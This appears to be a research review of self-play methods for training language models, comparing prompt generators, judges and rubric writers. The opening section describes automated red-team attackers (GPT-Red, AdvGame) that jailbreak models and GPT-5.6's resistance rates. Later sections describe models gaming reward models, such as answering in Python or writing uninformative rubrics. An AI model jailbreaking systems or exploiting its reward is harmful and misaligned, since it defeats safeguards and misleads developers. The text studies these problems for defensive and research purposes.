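A separate attacker can be reused in this way, which partly makes up for the extra resources it requires. AdvGame's attacker can also be reused, on a smaller scale. With ten tries per request, it jailbroke the original Qwen on 55.6% of HarmBench requests, more than PAIR or TAP but less than GCG.

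### What GPT-5.6 learned from it

GPT-Red had finished training before it wrote attacks for GPT-5.6, so the two never trained against each other simultaneously. But attackers and defenders did adapt to each other across releases, over weeks or months instead of a few training steps. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for earlier models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-Red then trained against earlier models before helping to train the next one.

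GPT-Red's success rate of under 4% against GPT-5.6 comes from the competition scenarios, where it could test drafts on GPT-5.6 itself. OpenAI ran this test without the extra protections its products have, so real attackers should do worse. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks on the harder sets, which included agentic coding, a whole area that OpenAI had kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors and ambiguous cases make a perfect score impossible on some of the tests.

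The gains were larger on direct attacks, which arrive in a message to the model rather than in outside material. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one type of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Across all of GPT-Red's direct attacks, GPT-5.6 failed on an average of 0.05% of attempts, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

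OpenAI also reports that the model's general capabilities were unaffected and that over-refusal tests found no sign that it had simply become less likely to act. By contrast, AdvGame and Self-RedTeam both made models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless prompts.

Two things make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and Wallace and colleagues don't compare it with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red or its relatives also wrote most of the test attacks, so a model that had learned to recognize their style would do well. The human-written attacks from 2025, all of which GPT-5.6 withstood, are a useful check on this, but people developed them against older models. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself would be a more demanding test.

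### Related work at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI was training attackers with reinforcement learning before GPT-Red. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used such an attacker to find and fix weaknesses in the agent that operates its Atlas browser. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning on malicious inputs. They place published work on defending Google's Gemini among earlier methods that either used untrained attackers or trained attackers on narrow goals in a few settings.

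GPT-Red covers only part of the problem, as it has had less training on harmful requests in ordinary conversation, multi-turn attacks, and attacks that use images. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks and says it will continue automated red teaming after release.

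## The view that models can train on open-ended tasks without any human prompts

Eva and the safety systems all start with existing prompts. A bolder view is that a model can write every task it trains on. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The literature survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found that self-play research is concentrated in such fields. Since 2025, several groups have extended the idea to writing, advice and conversation, where many answers are acceptable and quality is a matter of preference.

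Proponents argue that human prompts are expensive and finite, while a learning generator can keep supplying new ones at whatever difficulty the responder needs. The hard part is deciding which answers are good. Some groups use an ordinary reward model or the responder's own probabilities, while others also train the judge or have a model write grading criteria. "Zero data" in this literature means no outside prompts or answers during self-play. The models still learned from human text beforehand, and the reward models learned from preference data.

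### Language Self-Play: one model writes and answers

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, use one model in both roles. A special instruction tells it to write a task that will stress-test another model. Without that instruction, it simply answers. The two roles play a zero-sum game over the reward model's score $R$:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{gen}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{resp}}}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\text{gen}},\; y\sim\pi_{\text{resp}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

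At each step the model writes a batch of prompts and several responses to each. Response advantages are calculated much as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation. A prompt's advantage is the average score across all prompts minus the average for that prompt. If four prompts have average scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the overall average is 0.6, and the prompts' advantages are −0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.4. The update makes prompts like the fourth more likely. A KL penalty applies to both roles, partly to stop the generator from writing meaningless text that gets low scores.

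In some experiments this version, called LSP-Zero, eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one older reward model, the responder learned to answer most prompts in Python, even when code was no help to the user. The full method, LSP, therefore adds a quality score. A frozen copy of the starting model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, with one point for each criterion met. Two criteria concern the prompt, such as whether it is clear and specific, and five concern the response. With $V(x)$ as the average reward-model score for a prompt and $V_Q(x)$ as its average quality score, the two roles now receive

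$$\text{responder: } R(x,y)+R_Q(x,y), \qquad \text{generator: } -V(x)+V_Q(x).$$

The prompt generator and the responder are both rewarded for quality, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

The generator's new reward has the odd side effect of partly rewarding it when the responder does well, because most of the quality score depends on the response. If the quality score rose one for one with the reward model's score, the two terms would cancel and difficulty would no longer affect the reward. The generator's reward is highest for prompts on which the two judges disagree, when the frozen copy rates the exchange highly and the reward model rates it poorly. Some of those prompts will expose real weaknesses, and others a mistake by one of the judges.

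### Language Self-Play against training on a prompt dataset

Kuba and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Their baseline used GRPO on prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers on AlpacaEval with those of the original model. These are the win rates in percent:

| Training | From the original model | As a further stage after GRPO |
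|---|---|---|
| GRPO on Alpaca prompts | 40.9 | – |
| LSP-Zero | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| LSP | 40.6 | 43.1 |

Self-written prompts therefore did about as well as the dataset, and LSP also added 2.2 points to a model already trained on the dataset. Without the quality score, the same extra stage lowered the win rate slightly.

A 40% win rate can be an improvement over the original model because the comparison allows ties. Kuba and colleagues put the break-even point at one third, assuming that a model playing itself wins, ties and loses equally often. The break-even point is higher if ties are rarer, and a 40% win rate is an improvement only if more than a fifth of comparisons are ties. The ranking of the methods doesn't depend on the break-even point. An earlier OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca from a small set of human examples, so the baseline isn't quite training on human prompts.

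The gain from the further stage is also narrow. On Vicuna, the 80 conversational prompts within AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, which accounts for about 14 of the roughly 18 extra wins on the whole 805-prompt benchmark. Results fell on Koala, which contains more typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues think this is because the generator's prompts are more structured than real ones.

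The prompts also drifted toward impossible tasks. After 500 iterations, one sample prompt was a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student projects. After 1,000, another was a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 meters on a single scuba tank. After 1,500, a third was a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The responder flagged the last two as probably impossible and then attempted them anyway.

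### G-Zero: hints instead of a judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, object to judges altogether. A judge limits how good the responder can become, they argue, and the responder may learn to exploit the judge's taste for length or formatting. They train two models and no judge. (Confusingly, they call the responder the "Generator" and the prompt generator the "Proposer".)

The prompt generator writes a request together with a hint. G-Zero shows the generator an example in which the request is for a resignation email that keeps the door open for future work, and the hint is to give thanks for specific experiences and offer help during the transition. The responder answers once without the hint and once with it. The hinted answer becomes the preferred response in a DPO pair, and the unhinted answer the rejected one. The DPO prompt contains only the request, so the responder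 learns to write as if it had received the hint.

The generator's reward measures how much the hint changes the responder's view of its own first answer. For an unhinted answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to request $x$ with hint $h$,

$$\delta(x,h,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})\Big].$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, each token of the first answer becomes about 10% less likely on average once the responder sees the hint. A redundant hint leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, so $\delta$ stays near zero. Huang, Liu and colleagues conclude that $\delta$ is large only when the request is hard and the hint supplies something the responder lacked. The generator trains with GRPO, and its reward is $\delta$ minus penalties for hints longer than 200 characters and for near-duplicate requests.

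A large $\delta$ shows that the hint changed the answer, but not necessarily that it improved it. For example, a hint to write the resignation email as a pirate would also make the original email much less likely. The generator is instructed to write helpful hints, but its reward doesn't measure whether a hint helps or disrupts the answer.

This may be one reason G-Zero discards the half of the pairs with the highest $\delta$, even though it trains the generator to make $\delta$ high. Huang, Liu and colleagues give two other reasons: pairs with a small gap teach finer distinctions, and a very large shift may destabilize DPO or mean that the hint revealed the answer. The choice had little effect in their tests. The average over seven measures was 34.96 with the lower half, 34.04 with the upper half and 34.65 with no filter, compared with 33.95 before training.

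They also prove a guarantee for an idealized version. After enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies falls short of the best possible policy by at most an amount of order

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\eta_\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more data and $\eta_\delta$ measures the harm from pairs in which the hinted answer was actually worse. The theorem assumes that the generator's requests cover everything users will ask. It shows how mislabeled pairs limit the result, but it doesn't show that the filter keeps them rare, which is the main doubt about the method.

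After two rounds, the average across seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction training, and from 42.77 to 43.90 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Results on open-ended tasks were mixed, with the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rising from 24.1% to 27.9% on Llama but falling from 8.9% to 8.5% on Qwen. Qwen's largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, a competition mathematics exam, where its score rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, although over 70% of its training pairs concerned advice, writing and other tasks without checkable answers.

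### Why a frozen judge sets a ceiling

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) keep the judge but train it alongside the other two models. They argue that a frozen judge limits the responder to learning distinctions the judge already makes. Suppose a judge scores detailed travel plans above vague ones but can't detect wrong opening hours. Its scores are useful while some of the responder's plans are vague. Once all the plans are detailed, the remaining differences in score mostly reflect noise or style. GRPO scales up even small differences, so training continues but no longer improves the plans.

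Training the judge requires some source of correct preferences, which the earlier system *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lacks. *Multi-Agent Evolve* jointly trains one model to write questions, answer them and judge both, but rewards the judge only for putting its score in the right format. Turning off the judge's training lowered the average result from 59.9% to 57.2%, so correctly formatted scores evidently matter, but nothing in the judge's reward favors accurate ones. The system improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55.3% to 58.5% without real questions, mostly on tests with definite answers. Chen and colleagues warn that poorly chosen instructions can lead the generator to propose only open-ended writing tasks, which made the model worse on most of their benchmarks.

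A judge could instead train on its own rankings, treating the response it scores highest as the better one. Chu and colleagues reject this because it would reinforce the judge's existing biases. They look for pairs in which the way each response was made indicates which one is better.

### J-Zero step by step

The generator and responder start as copies of the same model, and the judge starts as an off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each iteration has three stages.

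1. **The generator trains for 5 steps.** It writes a batch of $N$ tasks, the responder answers each one several times, and the judge scores the answers from 0 to 1.
2. **The responder trains for 15 steps.** The generator writes a larger pool of tasks, J-Zero keeps those with the widest spread of scores, and the responder trains on them with GRPO to earn high scores.
3. **The judge trains for 8 steps.** It learns from new preference pairs on tasks held out for this purpose.

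With $\bar r_i$ as the average score of the answers to task $i$, the generator's reward is

$$r_i^{C} = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; 1-\bar r_i - r_i^{\text{rep}}\big) & \text{if the task has the right format}\\[2pt] -1 - r_i^{\text{rep}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad r_i^{\text{rep}} = \lambda\,\frac{|\mathcal{C}_k|}{N}.$$

The repetition penalty $r_i^{\text{rep}}$ depends on the size of task $i$'s cluster $\mathcal{C}_k$ of similarly worded tasks, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Suppose the answers to a task average 0.6, one other task in a batch of 16 resembles it, and $\lambda$ is 1. The generator earns $1 - 0.6 - 2/16 = 0.275$. An impossible task whose answers all score near zero would earn almost the full reward of 1. J-Zero removes such tasks from the responder's training set only at the next stage, because their uniformly bad answers have little spread in score.

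The judge trains on equal numbers of two kinds of pairs. In a role pair, the responder and the generator answer the same task, and the judge learns to prefer the responder's answer. The reasoning is that the responder has trained to answer such tasks, while the generator has trained only to write them.

In a decomposition pair, the generator splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the responder answers each, and the generator combines the results. For a family trip to Paris, the parts might be transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary. The judge learns to prefer the combined answer to one that the responder wrote in a single attempt. Role pairs alone would only teach the judge to recognize answers as good as the responder's current ones, whereas the combined answer is meant to be better.

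The judge then trains on both kinds of pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

### When the known order is wrong

Chu and colleagues checked the labels by asking another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to choose the better answer in each pair. In the first iteration the combined answer won only 21.1% of the time, so almost four in five of those labels were wrong. A weak responder can answer the parts badly, and combining bad answers doesn't help. The combined answer's win rate stayed below 50% until the fourth iteration and then rose to between 70% and 80%.

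Role pairs, by contrast, became less reliable. The responder's answer won 87.9% of comparisons at first and about 66% later, which Chu and colleagues attribute to harder tasks on which both models struggle. They present the two kinds of pair as complementary because role pairs are reliable early and the other kind late. But the judge trains on equal numbers of both throughout, and averaging their rates for the first iteration gives about 55% correct labels, little better than chance.

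Decomposition also suits some tasks better than others. Transport and hotels are fairly separate problems, but another of the paper's examples splits a character sketch of an 18th-century aristocrat into appearance, social status, personality, backstory, and "tone and style", and it is hard to see how a model could supply the tone separately from the rest. The two kinds of pair also conflict somewhat, because the generator writes the final combined answer, while role pairs are based on the assumption that the generator is the weaker writer.

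Role pairs can reinforce the judge's mistakes in a subtler way. Their labels don't come from the judge's current scores, but the responder was trained on the judge's earlier scores. If the responder has learned a habit that the judge wrongly rewards, such as padding answers with headings, its answers will show that habit more than the generator's do. Training the judge to prefer the responder's answers could then make the judge favor the habit even more.

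A separate test suggests this didn't happen on a large scale. On RM-Bench, which tests reward models on pairs with known answers, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the training run. It rose most, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs where the better answer is written more plainly. If the judge had started to favor polished writing more, its accuracy on those pairs would have fallen.

### J-Zero's results

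Chu and colleagues compare J-Zero with G-Zero and with R-Zero, a self-play method for mathematics that treats the responder's most common answer as correct. The table shows average scores on three open-ended benchmarks: AlpacaEval, a newer version of Arena-Hard, and a creative writing test.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58 | 13.23 | 16.97 |
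| G-Zero | 10.89 | 15.31 | 16.20 |
| R-Zero | 12.66 | 15.54 | 17.05 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 16.37 | – | – |
| J-Zero | 20.81 | 23.41 | 17.32 |

J-Zero's headline advantage of 8.0 points is its average lead over R-Zero on the two Qwen models. On tasks with checkable answers, the average gap is 4.2 points. The smaller Qwen model kept improving with J-Zero through all ten iterations that Chu and colleagues ran, but with R-Zero and G-Zero it peaked at the second iteration and then declined.

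The frozen-judge run is a fairer test of the central idea than the comparisons with R-Zero and G-Zero, which don't use a reward model. Having a reward model accounts for 3.7 of the 8.2 points by which J-Zero beats R-Zero on the smaller Qwen model, and training it accounts for the other 4.4. The frozen-judge run kept pace with J-Zero for three iterations and then leveled off, as expected from the ceiling argument. The timing also fits the label check, since the judge's training data was poor in those early iterations. Removing the decomposition pairs lowered the open-ended score from 20.8 to 18.7, and removing the role pairs lowered it to 19.6, so each kind helps on its own.

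The results with a smaller judge, of 3 billion parameters, fit the ceiling argument less well. The open-ended score was 19.6 when this judge was frozen and 22.3 when it was trained, both higher than the corresponding scores with the 8-billion-parameter judge. If a judge's ability sets the ceiling, the smaller model either judges these tasks better than its size suggests or has preferences closer to those of the benchmarks' graders. Training the judge raised the score by 2.8 points with the smaller judge and by 4.4 with the larger one.

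The gain nearly disappears on the Llama model, where J-Zero scores only 0.35 points above the untrained model and 0.27 above R-Zero. Unlike the Qwen models, Llama had already been through instruction training. About two thirds of the smaller Qwen model's gain came from AlpacaEval, where its win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. Much of this plausibly came from learning to behave like a chat assistant, which a good reward model can teach quickly and which Llama could already do. The models also differ in family and size, so a test on an instruction-trained Qwen model would help settle this.

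The comparison also shows how much these results depend on the setup. Huang, Liu and colleagues found that R-Zero lowered the AlpacaEval score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.9 to 8.0, while Chu and colleagues found that it raised the same model's score from 12.9 to 18.4. The two groups ran R-Zero themselves and used different graders, and the difference between their results is larger than any AlpacaEval gain that the G-Zero paper reports.

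### Models that write the grading criteria

A rubric, a list of criteria for one task, can also replace an answer key. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, which is usually easier than giving the whole response a single score.

In *ARISE-RL* (2026), the generator writes each task and its rubric together. It earns reward for output in a valid format and for tasks of intermediate difficulty, and a language model scores the responder against the rubric. The generator can therefore change the difficulty without changing the task. If its reward depended only on the average score, it could attach two criteria that every answer meets and two that none could meet. Every response would then score exactly one half, and the responder would learn nothing. The format check wouldn't catch this, since it requires only a task and a non-empty list.

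*DecoEvo* (2026) identifies a related danger in rewarding a rubric writer when the responder's scores rise. The scores may rise because the responder has improved or because the rubrics have become easier, and one can't tell which from the total score. DecoEvo therefore never uses the total score to improve its rubric writer. Instead, frozen models check whether the rubric is well made for the task and whether it can separate responses that nearly tied. *EvoLM* (2026) also trains a rubric writer alongside the responder, without human labels or a proprietary model.

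Rubrics can also guide the generator's choice of tasks. In *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026), a generator, a responder and a judge train together on research tasks. The judge's full assessments would be too long for the generator to read, so the system condenses them into a shared set of criteria. The generator uses these criteria to find the responder's weaknesses, and the system uses them to compare the tasks the generator proposes.

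In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) had one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write tasks, answers and rubrics, working from a passage of existing text, and then grade the answers. Its rankings correlated only weakly (0.34) with those of a stronger model. But for the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each task, the two models' rankings matched 85% of the time. DPO needs only such pairs, and training on them raised scores for creative writing by 2 to 3 points and for Arena-Hard by about 4. The task writer doesn't train in this system, so its prompts don't adapt to the responder.

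*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator, which reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. A frozen copy of the starting model, rather than the generator, writes a rubric from the same article and grades the answers. The responder sees only the task and has to search for the information.

They compared this with GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts. The same frozen model graded the answers in both cases, although a more powerful model had written the rubrics for the curated prompts. These are the averages over eight open-ended benchmarks:

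| Model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

This is stronger evidence than the Language Self-Play results that models can train without human prompts, because it covers three already instruction-trained models and found large gains over the starting models. It also shows that a frozen judge no larger than the responder can support at least three rounds of improvement.

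Kwan and colleagues found that writing the rubric was harder than applying it. Varying the grader's size between 4 and 32 billion parameters changed the average score by only 0.7 points, while having a 4-billion-parameter model write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8. The smaller model tended to leave out dates, names and amounts from the article, so almost any answer on the right topic could pass. The judge's advantage over the responder comes largely from seeing the article, so SCOPE needs a collection of documents even though it needs no human prompts.

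## The view that the prompt generator must be tied to outside data or guidance

SCOPE works from Wikipedia articles, and several groups argue that every prompt generator needs some outside material or guidance. They reason that a model trained only on its own questions and answers takes in no new information, and that a generator rewarded for difficulty may write hard prompts that teach nothing useful.

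### The argument from information

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, state the first part as a theorem. Let $X$ stand for the ability the model should acquire and $P_t$ for its weights after round $t$. In each round the model uses its weights and some random sampling to write training data, then trains on that data to reach $P_{t+1}$. If no other signal about $X$ enters the loop,

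$$I(X;P_t)\;\ge\;I(X;P_{t+1}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that doesn't know who won last month's election can't find out by quizzing itself.

The theorem's assumption no longer holds when training uses outside data or checks against ground truth. Running code or checking a proof in Lean therefore removes the limit, but R-Zero's vote among the responder's own answers doesn't. A reward model trained on human preferences also adds outside information, but only as much as the model contains. For preference training, the theorem leads to much the same conclusion as J-Zero's argument about frozen judges, that the responder can improve until it has learned what it can from the judge.

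The theorem is limited because it ignores how much computation a task takes. The truth of a mathematical statement follows from the axioms, so a proof adds no information in the theorem's sense, yet finding one can be very hard. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) accept in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that closed loops can make progress for this reason. For example, a generator could easily multiply two large primes and ask the responder for the factors, which are hard to recover from the product. The responder could learn from this exercise if it contains a pattern the responder is able to find.

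To capture this, they use a measure called epiplexity. Among all models $P$ of a given size and computing time, take the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log \tfrac{1}{P(D)}\big],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the model's description and the second term counts the bits of the data $D$ that it still can't predict. The epiplexity of $D$ is the value of $|P|$ for that best model. Random digits have almost none, because nothing in them is worth describing, and neither does an endless list of simple sums. Useful training data has a lot of structure that this particular learner can absorb.

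### Learnable information gain and its test

Wang and colleagues define a simpler quantity, learnable information gain. After each round they fine-tune a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's questions and answers. This small model then scores the text of the old round and the new one. With $\ell(D)$ as its average negative log-probability per token, the gain in round $t$ is

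$$C_t = \ell(D_t) - \ell(D_{t-1}).$$

If the small model fitted the old round perfectly, this would equal

$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1}),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of the text in round $t$ and $H$ is its entropy, or unpredictability. Suppose, to keep it simple, that a problem consists only of its topic, and that the last round was 90% algebra and 10% geometry. An even split in the new round gives a gain of 0.88. A round of nothing but algebra gives −0.22, because the mix has narrowed to what was already common.

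$C_t$ measures novelty relative to the previous round, which is less than the word "learnable" implies. Random text would score very high, and so would a loop that alternated between two old sets of questions.

It works fairly well as a warning signal. Wang and colleagues ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested each on MATH, a set of competition problems. "Vanilla" is a bare loop that doesn't select problems, and R-Diverse is a variant of R-Zero that does more to keep problems varied. The stopping rule ends training once $C_t$ has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the round in parentheses.

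| Method | Best round | Where $C_t$ says to stop | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 28.9 |
| STaR | 45.4 (9) | 44.9 (6) | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 47.6 (7) | 46.6 (6) | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 (9) | 47.2 (7) | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 (9) | 47.9 (8) | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 (8) | 48.4 (7) | 45.5 |

All six methods improved and then declined. Using $C_t$ to decide when to stop gave an average of 46.3%, slightly below the 47.0% from the usual practice of stopping when accuracy on held-out problems stalls. But $C_t$ needs no held-out problems.

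The theorem doesn't apply to the Vanilla loop, which fell furthest, because that loop checked answers against ground truth. A limit on new information would also more naturally cause a plateau than a fall of 14 points. A better explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that the model keeps training on answers it already finds likely and forgets the alternatives. Between rounds 4 and 15, the average number of distinct correct solutions among eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

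Their own method, ATRI, gives more weight to novel samples and applies the stopping rule. It averages 53.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for the same loop without either change. Training on outside questions after the stop raises this to 55.7%. These questions come from public mathematics collections, and ATRI prioritizes those that resemble questions the model gets wrong. It discards the published solutions, so the 2.1-point gain comes from new prompts alone.

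The evidence from Liu, Qi and colleagues is weaker. They followed Absolute Zero's recipe for nine iterations with a 3-billion-parameter model. The responder's rewards mostly rose, but epiplexity rose and fell, which they take as a sign that reward can improve without real learning. On one type of task, the epiplexity estimate jumped repeatedly between about 76,000 and 460,000 bits. The estimate comes from whichever training epoch compresses the data best, so a change of epoch may have caused the jumps. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated.

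### SGS: practice problems for unsolved theorems

The claim that hard prompts need not be useful has its best support in theorem proving. Bailey and colleagues built SGS (self-guided self-play) around a list of 3,323 target theorems. In each round, the generator writes a simpler, related problem for every target that the responder hasn't yet proved. The responder tries every target and every new problem eight times. A frozen Guide model, which began as a copy of the same base model, scores how closely each new problem relates to its target and how cleanly it is stated. The generator's reward is

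$$R = (1-s)\,g,$$

where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed and $g$ is the Guide's score. Problems that the responder never solves earn nothing, and neither do the easiest 30%. A problem that it proves twice in eight tries, with a Guide score of 0.8, earns 0.6.

When Bailey and colleagues hid the targets from the generator and rewarded difficulty alone, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets, even though the generator still wrote many problems of suitable difficulty. Showing the generator the targets produced most of the gain, even without the Guide. Adding the Guide raised the fitted ceiling, the share of targets the responder would eventually prove, from 65.5% to 67.1%. This difference is small, since the fitted ceiling can vary by about 1.1% depending on the data used.

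The Guide had a much larger effect on the problems themselves. In the run without it, the generator began to shift toward long statements that joined many alternatives with "or" after about 4 million model outputs. These eventually made up over 80% of its problems, compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. Such a statement is true if any one of its parts is, so it can be hard simply because the responder has to find a true part.

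After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter responder had proved more of the targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model could prove in four attempts at each. However, SGS had trained on those targets and had many more attempts. Measuring success on the targets also favors a generator that has access to them, so the results show that guidance helps with a chosen list of problems, but not that it makes a better prover in general.

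The guidance also drew on human judgment, as Bailey and colleagues read problems from a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. They expect a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a good practice problem changes as the responder improves.

### GASP: easier and harder versions of real programming problems

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, apply a similar idea to programming. They began with 601 older problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and kept as "goalposts" the 146 that their 7-billion-parameter model failed in all 100 tries, both before and after several runs of reinforcement learning. Training goes through three steps for each goalpost.

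1. The generator sees the goalpost and writes an easier version, called a lemma. GASP keeps the lemma if the responder solves it between 30% and 70% of the time.
2. The generator sees only the lemma and writes a harder version of it, called a lift. GASP keeps the lift if the responder solves it between 10% and 50% of the time.
3. The responder trains on both.

GASP also rejects problems that are nearly identical to earlier ones. In one example, the goalpost is to find how far a man in iron armor can roam on a grid where he gets stuck beside any magnet. The lemma is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the lift adds diagonal moves. Neither includes the magnets, which make the original problem distinctive. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that GASP doesn't check whether its problems lead back toward the goalpost.

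Jana and colleagues tested GASP on 216 newer LiveCodeBench problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 tries succeeded. GASP solved 33.7%, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero, which has no goalposts. Reinforcement learning on the real problems reached 33.1%, and combining it with GASP reached 34.5%. GASP's 2.5-point lead over Absolute Zero is a difference of five or six problems. They ran GASP three times and used the test problems to choose each run's best checkpoint, while the Absolute Zero result comes from a single published model. The goalposts also come from the same benchmark as the test, so the generator gets examples of what test problems look like as well as of what the model finds hard.

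GASP stands out more on the goalposts. Across the three runs, it solved 11 of the 146 at least once in 100 tries, while Absolute Zero solved none. Many of these were solved at some checkpoints but not others. A version that skipped the easier lemma step and went straight to hard problems solved only two, which suggests that the step matters.

### R-Few and SPICE: human examples and documents

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tie the generator to outside data more loosely in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. Their system, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The generator sees zero to five of these examples before it writes a question, and its reward is highest when the responder's success rate is 50%. The responder trains on questions of medium difficulty from both the generator and the web sample.

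*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents instead. One model plays both roles. As generator, it reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. As responder, it must answer without the passage. The documents are meant to solve two problems. A model that asks and answers from the same memory can't surprise itself, and its factual errors build up when it trains on its own answers. Liu, Jin and colleagues report that in R-Zero the share of correct answer labels fell from 79% to 63% over training.

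Yu and colleagues compared the methods' average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. They took the Absolute Zero and SPICE scores from the SPICE paper. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full web collection.

| Training | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | none, but runs code to check answers | 46.9 | 52.8 |
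| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few and SPICE beat R-Zero with both models, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. The size of the gain depends on who ran the baseline. In Liu, Jin and colleagues' own run on the same nine benchmarks, R-Zero averages 46.6 with the smaller model, which would increase SPICE's lead from 3.2 points to 4.8.

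Neither result isolates the effect of guiding the generator. R-Few's responder also trains on the human examples and their answers, and might have gained from them even with an unguided generator. Liu, Jin and colleagues ran SPICE without documents, and its average on a wider set of benchmarks fell from 43.9% to 40.7%. But removing the documents takes away both the new subject matter and the reliable answers. A much larger generator with no documents, a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, recovered a good part of the benefit for the smaller responder, reaching 43.0% against 44.9% for full SPICE. For the larger responder, training with this generator did worse than R-Zero.

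### What carries over to preference judges

All these tests use mathematics, code, proofs or questions with definite answers. Wang and colleagues say that they didn't test a learned reward model.

The benefit to variety should carry over, because it doesn't depend on how responses are scored. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* had several models write 1,000 prompts each and estimated how many distinct kinds of prompt each set contained. The highest estimate was 12.0 without examples and 29.1 when models drew on a pool of 175 human-written prompts, which itself scored 20.0. The experiment didn't train a responder on the generated prompts.

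Choosing targets is harder to transfer to preference training. SGS and GASP can identify a problem the model has never solved, but a reward model's score has no natural threshold above which a request for a wedding speech counts as solved. A developer could target requests whose best response still scores poorly, but these would include requests for which the reward model gives good responses low scores.

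SPICE's reliable answers have no direct equivalent when many responses are acceptable, and outside prompts don't correct a biased judge. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* tested nine judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. On average they chose the better response between 36% and 54% of the time, which is near or below chance. Giving them a list of criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%. For preference training, outside guidance for the judge may therefore matter as much as outside prompts for the generator. SCOPE uses its articles for both the tasks and the grading criteria.

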